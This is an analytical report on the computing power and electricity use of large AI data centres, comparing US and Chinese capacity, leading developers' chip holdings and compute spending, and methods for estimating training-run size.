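Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The evidence for this site is unusually good because SpaceX described it in the filing for its stock-market listing. As Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* explains, the filing lists three groups of Nvidia chips: 110,000 GB200s using 210 MW, 110,000 GB300s using 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more GB300s using over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes these as the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for switches and other equipment:

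(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW.

At about 2.5 H100e each, the 440,000 chips come to 1.1 million H100e. Images from June 2026 showed enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough gas turbines to generate about 900 MW, so the third group was probably in place by then.

An Epoch AI image showed only about 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 when Elon Musk announced that the site had reached a gigawatt, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site has since passed a gigawatt. The later estimate in the table is between the August figure and the 1,531 MW that Epoch AI expected by early 2027, so the increase probably reflects new hardware.

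Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's main campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building there, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW including cooling, and it chose 147 MW.

New Carlisle is harder to assess because, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, it has no external cooling equipment to measure. The estimate relies instead on regulatory filings, outside reporting and the efficiency of Amazon's Trainium2 chip. It implies that the site has about 1.2 million Trainium2s. Another Amazon site in Mississippi would hold about 320,000 more. The total of about 1.5 million is slightly above the 1.4 million that Amazon said had landed by February 2026, which is plausible if Amazon has installed more since.

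### Planned capacity and building times

Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes a design for Meta's Hyperion campus with five gigawatts of IT capacity, but none of it was operating in late November 2026. At Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt, a campus of that size would cost $190 billion with chips, or $60 billion without them, so the more than $50 billion announced may cover little more than the buildings.

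Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion have also changed. In early November, *Trends in AI* gave 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Three weeks later, *Meta Hyperion* gave 2.8 million on 1,117 MW by the end of 2028, and 5.2 million on 2,064 MW by the end of 2029. The new dates follow the local utility's schedule for building gas power plants. Three of the nine buildings were already complete in September 2026, so electricity is likely to delay the site longer than construction.

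OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites were to have more than nine gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Abilene alone had nearly three times as much by November. But OpenAI had pulled out of a planned expansion there, and the town of Lordstown, Ohio, which has another of the sites, had banned future data centres.

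A gigawatt site typically takes about two years to build. In January 2026, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* gave a range of just over one year to 3.6 years. Many of these build times are partly forecasts, since only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have passed a gigawatt of IT power.

xAI built Colossus 2 exceptionally fast, going from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months, partly because it started with an existing building and installed its own gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Even so, the site missed the November 2025 forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it would reach a gigawatt in February 2026. In April it had only 490 MW. Hyperion is now on course to take four years to reach its first gigawatt.

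### Huawei's Horinger campus

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied its three zones for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They excluded the north zone because its buildings have too little cooling for dense AI servers. The remaining four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

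Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August 2026. One satellite image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a blade moves while the satellite is recording. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December.

The cooling could support 286 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces this to 216 MW because only about 76% of the server racks in the area are reportedly occupied. The three working buildings account for 170 MW of the reduced figure. Cottier and Bye then considered which chips Huawei had available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the buildings hold 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

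Epoch AI estimated the cost at $6.4 billion by multiplying 170 MW by the cost per gigawatt it uses for every site, so the estimate is not evidence of Chinese prices.

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, based on Epoch AI's August estimate of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2. The later estimate of 1,475,000 H100e lowers the share to 5.5%, although nothing at Horinger has changed. The uncertainty about Horinger matters more than the choice of date, since even with the August figure, Horinger's share could be anywhere from 3 to 13%.

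Horinger has about as much computing power as the world's largest known AI data centre had in August 2024, a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100e. By this measure, China's largest sites are about two years behind. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* found that the record doubled every seven months after August 2024. The gap may widen, as Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

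### Compute per megawatt

Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 480 at Horinger. The August and later estimates for Colossus 2 each give the same ratio, but mixing the two dates by dividing the later 1.5 million H100e by the earlier 946 MW would give about 1,590, which is a third too high.

The 2.5-fold difference comes from the chips. Including its share of the server and network, each chip at Colossus 2 needs about 2,150 watts, 1.4 times as much as one at Horinger, but it performs 3.5 times as many operations:

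3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5.

This comparison mainly reflects published chip specifications, because Epoch AI inferred the number of chips at Horinger from the power available. If it misjudged the cooling there, its power and computing estimates are both wrong, but the ratio between them hardly changes.

US sites also differ in how much computing power they get per megawatt. New Carlisle's Trainium2s provide 790 H100e per megawatt, and the older Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 provide about 810, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI assumes about 2,540 at Hyperion, which will use later chips. Horinger's next building should add only about 270 per megawatt, because Huawei plans to fill it with the slower Ascend 950.

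To match the August estimate for Colossus 2 with the kind of chips it has at Horinger, Huawei would need about 2,300 MW of power and about 1.55 million chips. China could probably supply the power, but that many chips is slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026.

### Z.ai and other announced Chinese sites

In July 2026 Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had finished building a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. That would make it several times the size of Horinger. But Z.ai had switched on only part of it, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report. The report doesn't say whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

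Using a gigawatt of IT power would take about 665,000 chips like those at Horinger, or more than 40% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and Z.ai is unlikely to have obtained that many. The same person said the company had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 would need only about 75 MW. The gigawatt therefore probably refers to the capacity of the building and its electrical equipment, with a much smaller and unknown amount of computing inside. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites, neither of them Z.ai's, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One belongs to the data-centre company VNET and the other to Huawei.

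DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. The energy company Envision says it has completed the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility, also in Inner Mongolia, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and it is unclear what counts as a single unit.

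### Small, dispersed and undisclosed sites

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites under 100 MW, which attract less attention and are harder to find. The database may also miss large sites if their cooling is out of sight or the local authorities don't publish permits. Such records can be much harder to get outside the United States.

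The known Chinese sites make up a small part of the country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100e, including chips they rent abroad, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Horinger would be about 3% of that, and three sites of its size about 9%. In the United States, Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle together have 3.3 million H100e. If the United States has 72% of a world total of 45–55 million, those three sites also make up roughly 9% of its total. These numbers are all uncertain, but they give little reason to think that China's computing power is much more dispersed than America's, or that comparing the largest sites greatly exaggerates the US lead.

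A developer can also spread its work over several sites. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amazon's Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic, extends across three states. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one data centre only if they are within about 10 kilometres of one another, so none of its entries shows the size of the whole project.

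Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic as the user of the Mississippi site but marks this as speculative. At Colossus 2, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share the capacity in unknown proportions. The SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) discloses only that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity across both Colossus sites until May 2029, and that the agreements can end on 90 days' notice.

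## What electricity statistics show about the United States and China

Electricity statistics cover whole countries, including the small sites that satellite surveys miss, but they don't separate AI from other computing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates data-centre consumption in the United States and China by the same method. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), data centres worldwide used 416 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, 44% of it in the United States and 25% in China.

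| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World consumption, TWh | 360 | 416 | 485 | 945 |
| US consumption, TWh | 154 | 183 | 224 | 426 |
| Chinese consumption, TWh | 84 | 102 | 117 | 277 |
| US capacity, GW | 35 | 42 | 52 | 100 |
| Chinese capacity, GW | 20 | 24 | 28 | 67 |

Data centres' electricity consumption worldwide grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Data centres still accounted for little more than 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption.

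The United States leads China by a little less than two to one in both data center electricity consumption and capacity, compared with about six to one in capital spending and about seven to one in AI computing power. The electricity gap is smaller mainly because both countries also do a great deal of ordinary computing, and partly because China's AI chips do less work per megawatt.

### How the IEA makes its estimates

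Data on what data centres actually consume are patchy, so the IEA starts from the equipment inside them. It uses a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed over two decades. The main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, which comes from market-research firms such as IDC and Omdia. The IEA adds storage and network equipment, assumes a lifetime for each kind of machine, and estimates how hard the servers work:

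average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power).

For example, a server that draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load would average 6.5 kilowatts at 50% utilisation. The IEA then multiplies this figure by the PUE to include cooling and other overheads. Its average PUE for 2025 is 1.30 in the United States and 1.47 in China, so the same server would use about 8.5 kilowatts in an American data centre and 9.6 in a Chinese one. Without these overheads, the US lead in capacity is slightly larger, with 39 GW of IT power compared with China's 19 GW.

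Data centres use about half the electricity their capacity would allow. The 52 GW of data centre capacity in the United States would consume 456 TWh a year at full load, about twice the IEA's estimate of actual consumption, 224 TWh.

The Chinese figures are less reliable than the American ones. The IEA takes its assumptions about server lifetimes and utilisation from US estimates, so if Chinese servers are idle more often than American ones, its estimate for China is too high. Empty buildings shouldn't affect the estimate, because the IEA counts only installed equipment. It divides the world's servers between countries mainly using IDC's market data, supplemented by data-centre revenues, project databases and an index of how widely each economy uses digital technology.

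Company reports provide a partial check. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total for data centres and 20% more than the year before. However, the IEA had to infer the electricity use of Amazon's cloud division from its water use.

### How much of the electricity goes to AI

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres, meaning those with large numbers of accelerators, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025, just under a third of all data centre electricity use. The rest went to data centres that mostly run websites, company databases, video services and other ordinary software. In 2030 the split would be about even.

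AI-focused centres account for most of the growth. Their consumption rose by 50% in 2025, from about 100 TWh, so they contributed roughly 50 of the 69 TWh that all data centres added that year.

Epoch AI's chip counts also suggest that AI uses a minority of data-centre power. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. At 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, roughly the range between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, they would need 13–20 GW, or 16–24% of the world's 82 GW of IT capacity. AI's share of consumption may be higher, because its servers probably run closer to full capacity than others do.

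By the same method, chips running in the United States needed about 10–14 GW if they made up 72% of all running chips. China's 1.8 million H100e would need nearly 4 GW at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus. These rough estimates imply that the United States needs about three times as much electricity for AI as China. That lead is much larger than its lead in total data-centre electricity, but much smaller than its lead in computing power.

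How much electricity AI will need depends heavily on how much people use AI agents. Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion prompts a day would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But the IEA estimates that an agent working through a task in several reasoning steps can use about 50 watt-hours in the GPUs alone. At that rate, 200 million tasks a day would use as much electricity as ten billion prompts at 1 watt-hour each.

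### Growth to 2030

The IEA projections imply that US capacity will grow by about 14% a year between 2025 and 2030, and Chinese capacity by 19%. Chinese capacity would rise from 54% to 67% of the US level, but the gap would widen from 24 GW to 33 GW because the United States starts from a much larger base. If both growth rates continued after 2030, the gap would begin to narrow around 2032 and close around 2039. Few forecasts of AI hardware hold for that long, and the IEA treats its 2035 numbers as exploratory.

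Moody's also expects the absolute gap to widen, according to Caixin Global, but Moody's uses the IEA's capacity figures, so its forecast isn't independent evidence.

US consumption grew faster than China's in 2025, by 22% compared with 15%. The projection requires US growth to slow by more than a third and Chinese growth to speed up. The US slowdown is plausible because grid connections and equipment are in short supply. Faster growth in China is harder to explain, since AI servers drive most of the growth and China has trouble getting the chips for them.

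The IEA's world projection for 2030 may also be too low. It has hardly changed since April 2025, although US companies have greatly increased their spending plans. The IEA's alternative scenarios range only from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, and from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035. In its central scenario, companies install around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. But at Colossus 2's power per chip, the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would alone need nearly 13 GW.

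The IEA argues that physical shortages will restrain growth until about 2030. It cites analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If chip sales keep growing after that, either data centres will use more electricity than the IEA expects or many chips will sit idle until power is available.

According to Evans (2026), writing for the website Carbon Brief, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, kept its main scenarios for the whole energy system close to the previous year's. It also stressed the uncertainty the Hormuz crisis has created for energy markets.

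### Limits on US growth

US electricity companies have to adjust to rising demand after a long period of little growth. Consumption rose by 2.1% in 2025, and the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects growth of nearly 2% a year to the end of the decade. The projected rate is more than twice that of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

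Data centres caused around half of the increase in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, and the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* projects a similar share up to 2030. Data centres added 41 TWh in 2025, so total demand must have grown by about 82 TWh. If that was a 2.1% increase, the country used about 3,900 TWh, and data centres accounted for nearly 6% of it. Their share would be about 10% in 2030 on the IEA's projections.

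A developer can build a data centre in two to three years, but the electrical equipment and grid connection may take longer. The IEA gives average waits of two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. These figures are international, and waits in the United States vary widely by region.

Texas shows how quickly the queues have grown. By December 2024, large new customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for connections totalling 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue passed 230 GW in January 2026, compared with ERCOT's record demand of 85 GW.

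Most of those projects will probably never be built. If data centres still make up three-quarters of the Texas queue, they account for more than 170 GW, while the IEA expects the whole country to add only 48 GW of data centres by 2030. Even if all of that were built in Texas, it would be less than 30% of what developers have requested there. Grid operators have begun to require larger deposits and evidence that a project is ready, which should remove some speculative requests.

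Some developers plan to generate their own power from natural gas, as xAI did at Colossus 2. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 47 GW of such projects in the United States. When the IEA checked satellite images, it found land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

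The IEA calculates that developers building on-site plants need 30–70% more generating capacity than the demand they have to meet. They need the extra capacity because the load from AI servers can swing by more than half of its rated level within a second, and because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case one fails. If the 15–27 GW refers to generators, it could support about 9–21 GW of data centres. On-site plants also need gas turbines, and orders for those rose by 70% in 2025, so building a plant may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection.

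Batteries can absorb some of the swings, and the IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of battery capacity by 2030. Data-centre companies have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the IEA doesn't expect the first projects to start until around 2030.

Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US data centre projects, with an estimated value of $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers. If the project values also include computers, the 20 projects would have provided roughly 2–2.5 GW, a quarter or less of what the United States added in all of 2025.

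### China's power supply

China consumes roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, about two and a half times as much as the United States. Its demand grew by 5.2% in 2025, or about 500 TWh, which is slightly more than all the world's data centres used that year. To meet that growth, China's power plants had to produce almost 60 GW more on average. The new capacity has to be several times larger than that if much of it is wind and solar, since those plants often run far below their maximum. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that China's demand will grow by 5.5% in 2026.

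Data centres added 15 TWh of demand in China in 2025, about 3% of the country's increase, but they accounted for half of the increase in the United States. The IEA expects China's data centres to add another 160 TWh by 2030, about four months of growth in the country's total demand. US data centres will need an extra 202 TWh, about two and a half years of growth in US demand.

China also wastes some of the renewable electricity it could generate, because its grids can't always carry the power to customers. It lost 4.1% of potential wind output and 3.2% of potential solar output in 2024, and preliminary data show both losses above 5% in 2025, according to AEA, an energy association that summarised IEA figures. At 5%, China loses 50 TWh of every 1,000 TWh it could generate from wind and solar, which is more than 40% of what its data centres use. A data centre can't simply run on this surplus,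 because it is available only at certain hours and in certain places, and owners of expensive chips want to run them all the time.

Cheap electricity reduces a data centre's total costs only modestly, because the equipment costs much more than the power. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 would spend about $900 million a year on electricity at full load. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking for such a site cost $26 billion, or more than $4 billion a year over six years. Halving the price of electricity would save about $450 million a year, but paying 11% more for the equipment would cancel that saving.

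Some Chinese provinces subsidise electricity for data centres that use domestic chips. These subsidies mostly compensate for the chips' inefficiency. Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computation, so a Chinese operator who paid half the American price would still spend about a quarter more on electricity.

### Whether abundant power could let China overtake

The argument that China will overtake the United States in AI starts from a real American weakness in supplying power to new data centres. If US companies can't connect these data centres, more chips are of little use to them. China can supply power much faster, so it could make up for less efficient chips by running more of them. It also produces key inputs for the power electronics and batteries that US data centres need, and trade restrictions have already affected some of these goods.

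The argument fails for now because China doesn't have enough chips to use the power. At Horinger's power per chip, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would need only about 2.3 GW of IT power. Even running at full load, and including overheads typical of Chinese data centers, those chips would use about 30 TWh a year, or 6% of one year's growth in China's electricity demand.

To match Nvidia's output for 2026 with chips like those at Horinger, China would need resources on a very different scale:

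| Needed to match Nvidia's 23 million H100e | Amount | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 32 million | 21 times Huawei's output for 2026 |
| IT power | about 48 GW | 2.5 times China's IT capacity in 2025 |
| Electricity at full load | about 600 TWh a year | 14 months of growth in Chinese demand |

Supplying the electricity would be a major undertaking, but China could probably do it within a few years. No one expects Huawei to increase its production 21-fold in that time. China also doesn't seem short of data-centre projects. Senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in them, and by early 2026 China had cancelled a large number, according to the IEA.

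US power shortages alone would have to be very severe to close the gap. The IEA projects that the United States will add about 8.4 GW of IT power a year to 2030. If three-quarters of that goes to AI, at the efficiency of Colossus 2, it will support about 7.4 million new H100e a year. China was on course to gain about 1.7 million in 2026, including smuggled and licensed chips. The United States would therefore have to lose more than three-quarters of its expected growth before China added as much. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so the true threshold is probably higher. US companies can also build abroad, such as in the Middle East, where developers plan almost 10 GW.

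Power could become more important if China solves its chip problem. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030. At Horinger's efficiency, these chips would need 25–38 GW of IT power, so one year's output would need about as much as the IEA expects China to add in the five years to 2030. China's ability to build power plants and grids quickly would then be a substantial advantage, especially if American developers were still waiting years for a grid connection.

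## How much compute the leading developers use

Chip sales and electricity statistics don't show how much computing power the developers of the most capable models use, because most of them rent their chips or share them with a parent company. OpenAI has published the clearest figures on its own capacity. It was using 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), this was equivalent to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s, respectively.

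### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so each year's new capacity probably contains the same mix of models that Nvidia had recently sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power each one needs. With its share of the server and network, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, and a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts for 2.53 times the computing power. By the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had about three H100s or H200s for every two Blackwells. A fleet with that mix provides

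(3 × 1 + 2 × 2.53) ÷ (3 × 1,450 W + 2 × 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt,

so 1,900 megawatts would provide 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI also includes some older A100s and allows for errors in OpenAI's figures. Its median is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years and its computing power about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

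OpenAI didn't specify whether its gigawatts include cooling, but Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they don't. If they do, the total for 2025 falls to just over a million H100e. OpenAI's spending supports the higher estimate. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

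These figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

### Five US developers

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
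| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most, but their estimated ranges overlap so much that either could have had more.

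Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI had a reason to understate a competitor's capacity, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide around 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide nearly 1,000.

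For Google DeepMind, the difficulty is separating its share from the rest of Google's. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, and some goes to outside customers, including Anthropic. In the other half, DeepMind competes for chips with products such as advertising. Epoch AI assigns 35% of the first half and 57% of the second to DeepMind:

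3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. Alphabet's accounts provide some support for a large share. In 2025 the company spent $16.8 billion on a category that is mainly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google's own chips are also much cheaper than rented Nvidia ones.

The estimate for Meta also depends on how its fleet is divided among uses. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had perhaps 1.7 million running, and analysts think roughly half went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The SpaceXAI estimate is the most certain, because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips at its two Colossus sites. Even so, Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e, slightly above the median in the table.

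Developers have since begun renting capacity to one another. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents at the Colossus sites, but Anthropic was using at least 280,000 of them. Google also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs starting in October.

### Compute bills

| Spending on compute, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.43 | – |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
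| 2026 | 18.8 (first nine months) | about 50 (planned) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports. OpenAI's $50 billion plan comes from court testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's figure for 2026 is from the prospectus for its stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the expense for the first half of the year, and Sacra gives another $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than Anthropic spent in all of 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending growth at about fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

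These accounts allow a new check on the estimate for the end of 2025. Judging from the quarters on either side, Anthropic was then spending about $11 billion a year. At 2025 long-term contract prices of roughly $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 0.8–1.0 million H100e. Epoch AI's median of 1.19 million is still possible because Trainium chips are relatively cheap, but the true figure may be in the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

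Anthropic's spending has recently grown faster than its computing power because it has been paying more for compute. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, about half of its compute bill. Anthropic said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

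Under an agreement with SpaceX, Google pays $920 million a month for chips that probably amount to 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the long-term price of a year earlier. If Anthropic paid the same rate for its short-term capacity and $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour for the rest, its third-quarter spending paid for roughly 2 million H100e. In that case, its spending was about 3.5 times as high as at the end of 2025, but its computing power had only about doubled.

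Anthropic is now trying to replace expensive short-term capacity with long contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is almost 23 years of spending at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts run for up to 20 years, but others are much shorter. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Using all that capacity would cost over $30 billion a year, equal to most of what Anthropic was paying all its suppliers combined in late 2026.

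### Research, training and inference

OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development than for inference in 2024, and split it about equally between the two in 2025. An equal split would mean it had around 900,000 H100 equivalents for developing models at the end of 2025. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a smaller part went to the final training runs of released models.

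Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. The balance may have shifted toward inference, because Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and serving more customers takes more inference. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now proposes that the public be able to follow how developers allocate compute.

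The boundary between training models and serving customers is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, most of the time in modern reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which places the same demands on chips as serving customers.

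### How to size a training run

There are two common ways to estimate the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Someone who knows the hardware can calculate

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. Someone who knows the model can use

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

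Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters active for each token. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some operations, including those that relate each token to the ones before it.

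DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to allow both calculations. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek used 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which exchanges data more slowly than the H100 but has the same peak 8-bit speed. At full speed, the chips would have performed

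2.79 million × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Utilisation was therefore about 17% of the 8-bit peak. It was this low partly because DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic in more precise formats, which run more slowly. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated more than twice the compute the run actually used.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

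DeepSeek also gave a cost for V3 of about $5.6 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This is a reasonable price for the computing in the final run, and DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it to be the full cost of developing a leading model.

The figure also leaves out salaries, data, the cost of serving users and the full price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At $25,000 each, the usual price of an H100, the chips alone would have cost about $50 million.

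The excluded experiments probably used much more compute than the final run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If that was true of V3, the total was at least 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at the same rental price.

V3's training run was still small for its time. Meta reports that the largest version of Llama 3, released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than ten times as much as V3. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3 uses all 405 billion.

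### The growth of training runs

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That means it has doubled roughly every five months and increased about 10,000-fold in total. The trend covers models that were among the five largest when they came out. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, because chips have improved.

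Frontier training runs have also become about 40% longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but this trend can't continue for long. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts a very long run may do worse than one that waits and starts a shorter run later. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

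| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | outside estimate |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | developer's paper |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | published size and tokens |
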